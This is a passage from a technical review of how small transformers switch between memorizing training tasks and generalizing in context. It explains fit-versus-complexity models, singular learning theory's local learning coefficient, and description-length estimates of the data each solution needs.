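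These figures resemble the regression threshold of 64 to 256 tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues measured after 100,000 steps, but this is not evidence for the model because the constants were chosen by hand. The example is more useful for showing how the threshold grows with training. It would be about 42 urns at 10,000 steps and about 500 at a million, which is an increase of only about three and a half times for each tenfold increase in training.

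The table shows the same relation as a steep rise in switching time. Each fourfold increase in the number of urns multiplies the time by 13 to 15. Wurgaft and colleagues present such faster-than-proportional growth as a prediction of their model and observed it in urn experiments, although their longest runs departed from the predicted times. The formula does not guarantee it for every choice of constants. For long lists, the complexity term alone makes the switching time grow as D^(β/(1−α)), which is proportional to D when both exponents are 0.5, and the rest of the growth comes from the shrinking loss gap.

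The example shifts away from memorizing much more abruptly than real networks do. At 100,000 steps, η is about +62 with 64 urns and −56 with 256, and the weight on memorizing falls from 90% to 10% over a range of only about seven urns. The networks of Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, gave intermediate results with 182 and 256 tasks. The model can reproduce such a gradual change only if its fitted constants keep η within a few nats of zero over a wide range of task counts.

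Setting β to 0.2 and γ to 0.25 changes the switching times to about 23,000 steps for 64 urns and 183,000 for 256, so the threshold for a run of 100,000 steps is still between 64 and 256 urns. But the weight on memorizing is now 82% with 64 urns and 32% with 256. Very different constants can thus produce similar thresholds, and only the width of the transition distinguishes them.

### Estimating complexity with file compressors

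No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it with ordinary file compression. For each predictor, they take the Python code that implements it and any tables of numbers it needs, such as the composition of every training urn. They strip comments and unnecessary spaces from the code and store each table as differences between successive entries, which can reveal regularities. They then compress the code and tables together with four programs (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and keep the smallest result. This gives an upper bound on the true complexity, since a shorter program might exist.

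For urns and regression, measuring compressed length is close to counting tasks. The tables contain random numbers, which hardly compress, so the memorizing predictor's length is roughly a fixed amount of code plus a fixed number of bits per task. Any other measure that rises in proportion to D, such as the number of stored parameters, would have much the same shape. A good fit therefore supports a penalty that grows with the number of tasks more than compressed length in particular.

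The number of bits per task also depends on the numerical precision used to store each task, which has little to do with the network. Storing the urns in the example with 16-bit numbers would halve the size of the table but barely change the memorizing predictor's output. With the other constants unchanged, the switching time for 64 urns would fall from 22,000 steps to about 7,800. Refitting the constants can offset most of this change, so the fit sets the absolute scale of the penalty, and the compressors determine how it varies with D.

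Wurgaft and colleagues left the PyTorch library, which supplies standard numerical operations, out of the compressed bundle. Both predictors use the same operations, so including the library would add the same large amount to each compressed length. But compressed length does not reflect how hard an operation is for a transformer to carry out, which may vary even among operations that take one line of Python.

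This weakness became visible in their third setting, a classification problem. Each task is an item, given as a list of random numbers, paired with one of two labels. A sequence shows noisy versions of many items with their labels and ends with another noisy version of one of them, and the network must supply its label. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and compares the final item with a stored list of all D items. The generalizing predictor compares the final item with those in the context and copies the label of the best match.

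With 16-dimensional items and few tasks, the two predictors had almost the same loss and compressed length. Both terms in η were therefore small, and the formula gave the predictors roughly equal weight. But the trained networks behaved very much like the memorizing predictor. Under the theory, this would mean that storing a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying from the context, even though the two programs are about equally long.

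Wurgaft and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the generalizing predictor's code size by five in the three affected conditions. The formula then fit well, although it still gave memorizing too little weight at some low task counts. The correction is plausible, because copying from the context requires a network to match items across positions. But they introduced it after seeing the mismatch, and the compression procedure provides no rule for when to apply it and no reason for the factor to be five.

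### Tests on 72 maps

To test the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers in all three settings, varying the context length, the task dimension and the width of the feed-forward networks. For each combination, they trained 11 transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and recorded their predictions throughout training. The results for each combination form a map with the number of tasks on one axis and the number of training steps on the other. The 72 maps cover 792 training runs.

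They fitted α, β and γ separately for each map. An optimization program adjusted the three constants until the weighted average of M and G came as close as possible to the networks' predictions. The fit used 80% of the points on each map, leaving 20% for checking.

In regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. In classification, mean agreement was 0.92, and in the urn task, the mean rank correlation was 0.97. The fitted weight p also correlated with the relative distance, at 0.99 in the regression and urn tasks and 0.98 in classification.

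These scores are somewhat easier to achieve than they sound, because when M and G make similar predictions, as they do with 1,024 urns, any weighting of the two will be close to a network that resembles either. High correlations with relative distance are harder to achieve, because relative distance divides by the difference between M and G and so magnifies small shifts between them. But these correlations are not independent evidence, because the fit chooses p to bring the mixture close to the same network predictions that determine relative distance.

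Wurgaft and colleagues also removed each constant in turn, and the formula did worse each time. Without β, the penalty on complexity was far too severe and the boundary between the two behaviours was too sharp. Without α, evidence accumulated in proportion to training, and the predicted networks memorized much too quickly. These ablations show that the formula needs both kinds of flexibility, but not that β measures a real preference for short programs, since another slowly growing function of D might work equally well.

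### Prediction and fitting

Much of the formula was fixed before the fit, because the two predictors, the loss gap, and the compressed lengths all come from the tasks rather than from a trained network. Only three constants were fitted to 11 complete training runs. An earlier method by Core Francisco Park and colleagues fits the mixing weights separately at every point on the map, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of the same maps. That method also can't make predictions at points outside the fit, whereas the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues can.

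The held-out points come from the same maps as the points used for fitting, so success on them indicates that the formula interpolates well between known combinations of task count and training time. It is weaker evidence that the formula holds for longer training, more tasks or a different network. Each map has its own three constants, 216 in all, and forecasting the threshold of a new network would require knowing its constants before training it. Some regularities could help, such as a fall in β as networks get wider, but Wurgaft and colleagues do not derive the constants from the architecture.

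A stricter test would compare the formula with a different three-constant curve that also rises with N and falls with D but does not involve complexity. If that curve fitted equally well, the formula's close fit would be weak evidence about why networks switch. The ablations do not rule this out because they compare the formula only with reduced versions of itself.

Some of the additional predictions that Wurgaft and colleagues drew from the model test it more than others. The formula implies that the relative distance follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and the measured curves do have this form. But they fitted a separate logistic to each run, with three further constants. The model also implies rapid change near the boundary between the two behaviours, which they checked by calculating the curvature of the same fitted logistics. A logistic always bends most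 on either side of its midpoint, so the choice of curve largely guaranteed this result.

The height of the curves is a more informative test, and the model matches it imperfectly. Since the evidence term grows without limit, the weight on memorizing should eventually reach 1 whenever memorizing has the lower loss. But in the main experiments, which used a constant learning rate, the relative distance often appeared to level off below 1, which the three constants cannot reproduce. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer to the predicted curve, but the improvement was sensitive to details of the training procedure.

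### More than two predictors

All three settings suit a model with exactly two candidate predictors, but the Markov-chain setting of Gibson and colleagues has four. Two are general rules, one based on overall frequencies and the other on transitions. Each has a memorizing counterpart that uses the same statistics to infer which training chain produced the sequence.

The posterior formula extends easily. Each predictor Q receives a weight proportional to

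exp(−γN^(1−α) L_Q − ln 2 · C_Q^β)

and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Wurgaft and colleagues expect this extension to be straightforward. It would provide a harder test, because the same three constants would have to account for the order in which four behaviours appear as well as the time of a single switch.

The outcome would also be harder to measure. Gibson and colleagues found that, with many training chains, a network can resemble both predictors based on overall frequencies, because both are close to a uniform guess. In that case, the network's outputs alone could not determine how much weight each predictor should have.

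### Support and challenges from later work

Work outside this group of experiments supports the general idea of a tradeoff between fit and description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats supervised learning as two-part compression, in which the best solution minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the data encoded with its help. A short, crude solution has the smallest total length when there is little data, and a complex one replaces it once its better fit saves more bits than its longer description adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, as the amount of data grew, neural networks switched between features in the same order as an optimal two-part compressor.

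Two-part compression is the special case of the posterior odds with β = 1 and evidence proportional to the amount of data. The urn calculation above shows how far the thresholds predicted by this special case can be from the measured ones, so agreement on the order of solutions does not imply agreement on when one solution replaces another.

The same mathematical form also helps predict how trained language models respond to examples in a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to the responses of an 8-billion-parameter model, using log odds in which evidence again grows more slowly as examples accumulate. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out responses.

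Cagnetta and Christensen object that the model is phenomenological because it assumes a power law and a simplicity bias, then fits constants to the behaviour it is meant to explain. For urns, they derive, without fitting any constants, the amount of data at which memorizing takes over, and find that it grows in proportion to D. Their law concerns the size of a fixed training set, with the training procedure tuned for the best result. Wurgaft and colleagues' faster-than-proportional switching time is measured in steps, in runs that generate new sequences at every step, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. A network might have enough data to memorize long before it has had enough training to do so.

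*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) challenges compressed length more directly. It analyses linear regression with kernel machines, which predict from the similarity between inputs and, unlike transformers, do not learn new features during training. Given more data, a kernel machine learns more of the memorizing predictor's polynomial components, simplest first. The simplest depend only on the mean and spread of the training tasks, while later ones depend on finer statistical details of the particular tasks. Keeping only the components up to third degree gives something close to ridge regression.

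On this view, the general method is an unfinished version of the memorizing one, and a network generalizes because it has not yet fitted the rest of the memorizing method. The explanation does not require two separate, competing solutions. It still relies on a preference for simplicity, but it penalizes the components of a function instead of a stored list.

Turnbull and Simon tested the difference on 12-layer transformers, each trained on a set of 256 regression tasks in eight dimensions. The sets all had the same mean and the same spread in every direction. They differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which describe how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. One set consisted of ordinary random draws. The fourth-order departure from a normal distribution was 30% of its usual size in a second set and zero in a third.

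All the networks first approached ridge regression. The one with ordinary tasks began to memorize earliest, and the one with the reduced departure began later. The network whose tasks had no departure at fourth order kept generalizing throughout training. The memorizing predictors for the different task sets also performed slightly differently on new tasks, but Turnbull and Simon report that this does not explain the difference in timing.

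Compressed length does not easily explain this result. All three lists contain 256 vectors, so their tables should be about equally long. If anything, the two altered sets permit a shorter description, because every task has a mirror image that a program could generate instead of storing. A shorter description should make networks memorize earlier, but these networks memorized later or not at all. The result covers only one task count and one family of problems, and it does not refute the idea of a tradeoff. But it is strong evidence that the complexity penalty depends on more than the number of stored tasks.

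Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simple relation between a solution's program length and how complex it is for a transformer to implement, which they call a crucial limitation. They suggest instead measuring how many effective parameters a particular network uses to implement the solution. This measure would depend on the architecture, and could in principle reflect that copying from a context takes a transformer many parameters or that one set of 256 tasks is harder to memorize than another.

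## Singular learning theory: complexity read from the shape of the loss surface

Singular learning theory provides a way to count the effective parameters a network uses for a particular solution. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of Bayesian statistics for models with redundant parameters, such as neural networks. Carroll and colleagues used it to explain why some of their regression networks approached ridge and then left it. Their explanation is again a tradeoff between fit and complexity, but the complexity penalty comes from the shape of the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the weights) instead of the length of a program.

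### Why the number of weights is a poor measure

Classical statistics often measures a model's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters. A transformer has the same number of weights whether it memorizes or generalizes, so this count does not favour either solution. It also overstates how much of the model the training data determine.

A tiny network might multiply its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. If the data follow y = 2x, the weights a = 1 and b = 2 fit perfectly, but so do a = 2 and b = 1, or a = 4 and b = 0.5. The data determine only the product of the two weights, so the weights can move along the curve ab = 2 without changing the loss.

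Large networks have many such directions. A ReLU unit, a common building block, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. If a solution ignores a unit's output, the weights into that unit can take any value. The number of free directions depends on the solution, so a measure that accounts for them can distinguish memorizing solutions from generalizing ones within the same network.

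### Measuring complexity by volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned Watanabe's theory into a measure for individual trained networks. Take a trained solution and all the nearby weight settings whose loss is higher by less than a small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights to half the error takes about λ more bits.

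Suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂², which has its minimum where both weights are zero. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, these settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. The network with output abx also has an LLC of ½, because its settings with near-minimal loss form a thin band around the curve ab = 2. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is even flatter around the origin, and its λ is ¼.

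When a model has p parameters and none is redundant, λ is p/2. One can therefore read 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests LLC estimates on a network that uses only matrix multiplication to map 100 inputs to 100 outputs through a narrower middle layer. With a middle layer of 10 units, the network has 2,000 weights, but the functions it can compute have only 1,900 degrees of freedom, so λ should be half that, or 950. As the middle layer widened, the estimated LLC followed the shape of the theoretical curve, but with the two coefficients about 13% to 14% too low.

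### From volume to posterior odds

A Bayesian treatment of a network assigns a probability to every possible setting of its weights. After n samples, a setting whose loss is higher than the best nearby loss by much more than 1/n has almost no posterior probability. The total probability near a solution with average loss L is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of settings within 1/n of that loss. This volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

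F = nL + λ ln n + smaller terms

A lower free energy F means a higher posterior probability. For a model with p non-redundant parameters, the penalty is (p/2) ln n. This penalty follows the same law as the extra loss the generalizing predictor incurs by estimating a task from its context, but here the unknowns are the network's weights and the data are the training samples.

Now compare a generalizing solution with a memorizing one. Let ΔL be the loss gap and Δλ the memorizing solution's LLC minus the generalizing one's. Subtracting the two free energies and ignoring the smaller terms gives

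ln(odds in favour of generalizing) = Δλ · ln n − n · ΔL

If both differences are positive, the generalizing solution is more probable until n/ln n exceeds Δλ/ΔL. After that, the memorizing solution is more probable, because the evidence for it grows in proportion to n while the penalty grows only in proportion to ln n.

If Δλ is 20 and ΔL is 0.01 nats per sample, the ratio Δλ/ΔL is 2,000, and n/ln n reaches this value at about 19,800 samples. Adding training tasks should raise Δλ and lower ΔL. If Δλ doubles to 40 and ΔL halves to 0.005, the ratio becomes 8,000 and the switch moves to about 91,400 samples.

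This switch is abrupt. In the first case, the probability of the generalizing solution falls from 90% to 10% over about 490 samples. The smaller terms can also change when the switch happens, since they include the prior probability near each solution and may not cancel. If they favoured generalizing by 50 nats, the switch would happen at about 25,300 samples instead of 19,800.

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues keeps the penalty constant during training and gives additional training less and less weight as evidence, whereas the free energy formula has a slowly rising penalty and counts every sample in full. The free energy formula has no exponents to fit to a network's behaviour, but it requires an LLC for each solution, and exact values are known only for a few simple kinds of model.

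### Three regimes of task diversity

Additional tasks narrow the loss gap. They should also raise the LLC of the memorizing solution, because the network has to encode more task vectors. Carroll and colleagues derive three patterns from this.

| Number of tasks | Memorizing solution compared with ridge | Predicted course of training | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to memorizing | 1 to 4 tasks |
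| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Towards ridge first, then to memorizing | 16 to 128 tasks |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | To ridge, with no departure during the run | 362 tasks or more |

Memorizing can be the simpler solution when there are very few tasks. With a single task, a network can multiply every input by one fixed vector and ignore the examples in the context, while ridge regression has to estimate the vector from them.

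The predicted boundaries are not sharp, and networks near them showed partial versions of the patterns on either side. With 6 or 8 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell only partway towards ridge's before rising. With 182 or 256, it fell towards ridge's and then rose only partway back. The task counts in the last column come from the training runs, as the theory does not specify them.

### Following the networks through training

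Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on between 1 and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks. They trained one more network on a new task for every sequence, which amounts to infinitely many tasks. All the networks started from the same weights.

To compare them, Carroll and colleagues saved each network's weights about 2,200 times during training. They ran every saved version on the same 512 sequences, generated from one task that belonged to every finite task set. Each version made 16 predictions per sequence, which gave 8,192 numbers. They treated these numbers as the coordinates of a point, so each training run became a path through these points. They applied principal component analysis to all the paths together, a method they call joint trajectory principal component analysis.

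The two main directions accounted for 27.5% of the variation. A network's position along the first followed its loss on the shared task, which roughly indicates how far training had progressed. The second separated dMMSE from ridge. Carroll and colleagues added these two ideal predictors to the map only after finding the directions, so the method did not guarantee that the predictors would lie apart.

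On this map, the paths of the memorizing networks bent more towards ridge as the number of tasks rose. Carroll and colleagues infer that the ridge solution influences training even in networks that end up memorizing, and that its influence grows with the number of tasks.

Principal component analysis can turn even random drift into smooth curves with turning points, so the bends alone would be weak evidence. However, they coincide with the lowest point of the network's separately measured loss on new tasks. This loss was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64, and step 29,700 with 256. This fits the prediction that networks trained on more tasks take longer to turn towards memorizing.

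### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with 2.65 million dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate how much the loss rises when the weights wander around the trained solution. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes many small steps from the trained weights. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, a weak pull back towards the starting point and some random noise. The estimate is

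λ̂ = s × (average loss during sampling − loss at the trained weights)

where s controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss over random movement. If many directions are free, the weights can drift along them without much effect on the loss, and the estimate is low. With s = 30 and an average rise in loss of 0.5, for example, the estimate is 15.

For each network, Carroll and colleagues ran the sampler eight times, for 4,000 steps each, and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run. They set s to 30, aiming for the highest value that kept the estimates stable. In theory, s should be n/ln n, which equals 30 for only about 150 samples. The estimates therefore describe a fairly broad neighbourhood of each solution, whereas the exact LLC describes the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

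The ideal predictors are formulas without network weights, so they have no LLC. Carroll and colleagues instead measured fully trained networks, using those trained on few tasks to represent dMMSE and the one trained on infinitely many to represent ridge. The LLC of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and exceeded that of the ridge network as transience appeared. Networks trained on many tasks had LLCs close to the ridge network's. Three smaller versions of the transformer gave similar results.

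This crossing is the strongest support for the explanation because the measurements could have contradicted it. If the memorizing networks had kept a lower LLC than ridge throughout the intermediate range, memorizing would have had both lower loss and lower complexity, and the theory would not have explained why networks move towards ridge before they memorize.

### Gaps in the measurements

The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising above 32 tasks, although a list of 128 tasks holds four times as much information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may not fully approximate dMMSE. If the plateau is real, a growing complexity penalty cannot explain why networks trained on 128 tasks moved away from ridge later than those trained on 32, and the shrinking loss gap would have to account for the whole delay.

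Some sampling runs had also not settled when measurement began, including those for the final weights of networks with few tasks, which supply the memorizing LLC. The remaining drift was small, below 2% for 22 of the 25 network versions that Carroll and colleagues checked. A stricter statistical test indicated that most runs were far from settled, but the researchers judged the test too sensitive to tiny trends.

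At high task diversity, no network reaches the memorizing solution, so there are no weights at which to measure its LLC. Without that value, one cannot calculate where the log posterior odds change sign. The theory predicts the order in which the three patterns appear as tasks are added, but not the number of tasks at the threshold.

Measurements during training gave mixed support. If a network moves from the simple ridge solution to a more complex one, its LLC should rise. Carroll and colleagues saw the LLC spike in some networks towards the lower end of the intermediate range. With more tasks, the spike was weaker or absent. The LLC of all the networks fell late in training, which may have hidden a rise.

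Setting n to the number of training sequences does not produce the missing threshold. Ridge's excess loss, calculated earlier, is about 18.1 nats per sequence at this noise level. With 362 tasks, the memorizing predictor's excess loss is at most ln 362, or 5.9 nats, so memorizing lowers the loss by at least 12 nats per sequence. Over the 153.6 million training sequences, the total reduction is more than 1.8 billion nats.

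The penalty must be far smaller than this. An LLC is at most half the number of weights, which is 1.325 million here, so the penalty, the LLC times ln n, is at most about 25 million nats. If this network can implement dMMSE at all well, the formula implies that it should have memorized long before training ended, but it finished close to ridge. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions, and they leave open why networks with many tasks never switch and how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference.

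### How reliable are LLC estimates?

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. Mathematicians have worked out exact LLCs for these networks, which made it possible to check the samplers' estimates on models of up to about 100 million weights.

The sampler that Carroll and colleagues used was accurate only within a narrow range of step sizes. It consistently underestimated the LLC for solutions with the most free directions, but not for more typical solutions. In a small language model, it could also return plausible but wrong values without warning. A variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight was accurate over a wider range and ranked networks by LLC more reliably.

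The ranking matters most for task diversity, because the argument depends on the number of tasks at which the memorizing solution's LLC overtakes ridge's. If the sampler's error depends on how many free directions a solution has, it could shift that number. Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for every network to make the comparison fair, but this does not remove the risk. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 from sampler settings carried over from another type of network, which is too uncertain for a close comparison.

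Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) offer an independent check in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which applies two-part compression to models with redundant parameters. They proved that some two-part code for n data points is only about λ ln n longer than the ideal encoding, the same penalty as in the free energy formula. The LLC therefore also measures description length, in terms of the network's own weights instead of Python code.

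Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher estimated LLCs needed more values to stay within that limit. For models of up to 6.9 billion weights, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98.

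This result supports LLC estimates as a measure of complexity, but not every detail of the theory. The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of values. The LLC also rose during training, so any other quantity that rose steadily would correlate with it. Rounding the weights of the regression networks in the same way could show whether the plateau above 32 tasks is real or a sampling error.

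### Evidence from other tasks

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports an intervention, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets. A network could fit the training data perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other and changed the training data accordingly, which shifted the share of networks that learned each rule in the predicted direction. However, both rules had the same training loss, so the experiment tested the preference for a low LLC but not how that preference trades off against fit.

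In grokking, roughly the reverse of transience, a network memorizes its training examples first and generalizes much later, with little change in training loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied it in small networks that learn addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 training runs, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalize. At equal loss, the free energy formula favours the lower LLC, so the direction of the change fits the theory.

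In this experiment, the evidence that memorizing is more complex is the measured fall in the LLC. Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC in these networks, but the formulas do not establish this. For this network, the memorizing formula gives at most about 27,000, partly because it assumes a fixed first layer. The general formula for the later solution gives about 81,000, though the true value is lower if the network uses only some of its units.

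The theory can thus explain a move towards memorizing or away from it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) distinguishes switches that lower the loss but raise the LLC from switches at equal loss that lower the LLC but raise the smaller terms. Measured LLCs are therefore essential, since without them the theory could explain either move equally well. A memorizing solution does not always have the higher LLC. When Lakkapragada compared two different models on sine waves, the memorizing one had the lower LLC because it had so many redundant weights.

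The rise in complexity seen in transience also occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* and tested it on a simple grid world. The gap between the system's reward and the best possible reward shrank in steps, and its LLC rose at the same points.

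The timing of these switches has proved harder to predict than their direction. Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and the relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation in grokking time. In a second type of network, even the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect the switches. Cullen and colleagues use the theory only to determine which solution is more probable for a fixed set of data, and treat the time of the switch as a separate question about the training process.

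For urns, one can measure complexity without the sampler by counting the parameters of the task list instead of the network's weights. A list of D urns with V colours has about DV parameters. For a learner that estimates the list from data, Cagnetta and Christensen derive an excess loss of half the number of parameters divided by the number of training draws.

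## Counting parameters: how much data each predictor needs

The minimum description length principle, the basis of the two-part compression described earlier, turns a parameter count into a complexity penalty by assigning each parameter a number of bits. A sender first describes a predictor and then encodes the data with it. Encoding an outcome with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the length of the second part of the message equals the predictor's total loss in bits.

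In one example from Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the sender chooses among nine candidate predictors, and naming the choice takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Suppose the candidates are coins that land heads 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the time, and the real coin lands heads 60% of the time. Encoding the tosses as if the coin were fair takes one bit per toss and no bits to name a predictor. The 60% candidate takes 3.2 bits to name and 0.971 bits per toss, so it gives a shorter message only after about 109 tosses.

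Stating a continuous parameter exactly would take infinitely many bits, but the data never justify that much precision. After n observations, sampling error leaves an estimate uncertain by roughly 1/√n, and stating it to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. The number of bits needed to store an urn therefore depends on the amount of data, rather than on an arbitrary choice of numerical format as it did under file compression.

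### Coding without stating the predictor

In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained learner. The sender encodes the first item with it, both train it on that item, the sender encodes the second item with the updated learner, and so on. By the end, the receiver has all the data and can train the same final predictor, so the sender never needs to send the predictor itself. The message length is the sum of the learner's losses on each item before training on it, which is the area under its learning curve.

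The add-one rule works as such a code. It gives the earlier run of four reds and one blue a probability of 1/30, whatever the order, so the message takes 4.9 bits. A predictor fixed at 80% red, the best choice in hindsight, would need 3.6 bits. The add-one rule uses 1.3 bits more because it has to learn the urn's composition along the way. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret and treats it as a complexity penalty. *Predictability, complexity and learning* gives the general principle that, in the right units, the area under a learning curve is the amount of useful information the learner has accumulated. By this measure, a predictor is simple if a learner can learn it from few examples.

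Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied the method to neural networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length needed without a model. A network that predicts the labels this well usually has far more than 4,100 weights, so the number of weights greatly overstates how much information it had to learn from the data.

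Marty and colleagues used prequential coding to predict the amount of data at which networks change solutions. Some of their images contained a handwritten digit, whose shape indicated the label, and a watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns. Memorizing the watermarks gave better predictions but took more examples to learn. To estimate each solution's code length, they trained separate networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They then calculated the data-set size at which the more complex solution had the shorter total code. Across all their experiments, which included switches away from a misleading colour cue, the calculated and measured sizes had a correlation of 0.976. By their calculation, a larger bank of watermarks delays the switch, much as additional tasks delay memorizing. The real networks shifted gradually, although the calculation gives an abrupt switch.

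These prices came from training networks on each solution. Predicting a switch from the task alone requires a way to calculate them.

### What next-item training minimizes

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that in-context learners minimize a prequential code length. A transformer that predicts each item from the preceding ones is itself a learner, and reading more of the context takes the place of training. Its total loss on a sequence equals the prequential code length of that sequence. Lowering this loss therefore favours networks that infer an accurate and simple rule from each context.

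To isolate the effect, Elmoznino and colleagues compared a network trained to predict the next label with a control trained to reproduce the label of an example already in its context, which rewards only fit. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The next-label network made smaller errors on new tasks when the context was short, but the two did equally well when it was long, as expected if simplicity matters most when data are scarce. On noisy straight lines and cubic curves, the control network also fitted unnecessary higher-degree terms.

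With plenty of Mastermind data, however, an ordinary network trained from scratch on each data set did better than the in-context learner. The language model GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that used only the frequencies of earlier answers.

This training reduces the complexity of the rule inferred from a context, but not the complexity of the network that infers it. A complete description of the data would also have to include the learner, so Elmoznino and colleagues add a term for it. The term is negligible when the learner is a short program, such as a standard training algorithm. A memorizing transformer, however, contains a list of D tasks, and the training loss does not count the length of that list. The memorizing predictor has the lowest average loss on training sequences, so it also has the shortest prequential code for them. The result explains why in-context learners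 avoid overfitting their contexts, but not why a network would prefer ridge regression to dMMSE. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest only one explanation for the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, which is that the network may have lacked the capacity to encode such a diverse set of tasks.

The missing charge reappears when a network has to learn the list from a limited amount of data.

### The data needed to learn D urns

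Cagnetta and Christensen calculate this data requirement for urns without fitting any constants to networks. Their fixed training set has N sequences of T draws each. They consider an ideal Bayesian learner that knows the numbers of urns and colours but must estimate the urns' compositions. No predictor built from the same data can have a lower loss averaged over random sets of urns. The ideal learner's loss curve therefore limits how quickly a network can memorize.

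Write P for the compositions of all D urns. On a new sequence from one of them, the memorizing predictor knows P and the learner has only the training set. An ideal predictor's average loss equals the entropy that remains given what it knows. The learner's excess loss is thus the reduction in entropy that knowledge of P would bring, which is the mutual information between P and the new sequence, given the training set. By the chain rule for mutual information,

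excess loss on one sequence = I(P; N + 1 sequences) − I(P; N sequences)

The learner loses exactly as much on the new sequence as that sequence would teach it about the urns.

P contains D(V − 1) free numbers, V − 1 for each urn. Clarke and Barron's result for smooth families gives the information that N sequences carry about them:

I(P; N sequences) ≈ [D(V − 1)/2] ln N + constant

One further sequence raises ln N by about 1/N, so the excess is D(V − 1)/(2N) nats per sequence. Dividing by T gives

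excess loss per draw ≈ D(V − 1)/(2NT)

Subtracting one approximation from another is unreliable when their errors are larger than the difference. Cagnetta and Christensen deal with this by proving that the excess never rises as N grows, which lets them bound it above and below by averages over long blocks of sequences. The law also requires sequences long enough to determine the compositions, and five draws are enough for up to V(V + 1)/2 randomly chosen urns.

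A shorter argument leads to the same formula. Identifying which urn produced each sequence adds at most ln D nats of loss per sequence. Once the learner can do this, it can pool the draws from each urn, which gives it about NT/D draws per urn. The add-one rule's excess loss after m draws is about (V − 1)/(2m), and substituting NT/D for m gives D(V − 1)/(2NT).

Take 512 urns with 32 colours and sequences of 128 draws. Five draws suffice for up to 528 urns with this many colours, so the law applies. There are 15,872 free numbers, which Cagnetta and Christensen round to DV = 16,384. They place the arrival of memorizing near the point where the training set has one draw for each number:

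N_spec = DV/T = 16,384/128 = 128 sequences

Memorizing is far from complete at that point, because 128 sequences can come from at most a quarter of the 512 urns. The excess formula is not valid there either, since it gives 0.48 nats per draw, and even a uniform guess over the 32 colours is at most 0.41 nats worse than the memorizing predictor. N_spec is best read as the rough amount of data at which memorizing becomes worthwhile.

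With a hundred times as much data, or 12,800 sequences, each urn has supplied about 25 sequences and 3,200 draws. The excess is now 15,872/(2 × 12,800 × 128), or about 0.005 nats per draw. The add-one rule is at least 0.127 nats per draw worse than the memorizing predictor, so the ideal learner achieves about 96% of the possible gain from memorizing. Its estimates of the colour shares are still approximate, with a standard error of about 0.003 for a share of 0.031. Recording them to many more decimal places would not improve its predictions.

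### The data needed to learn the general rule

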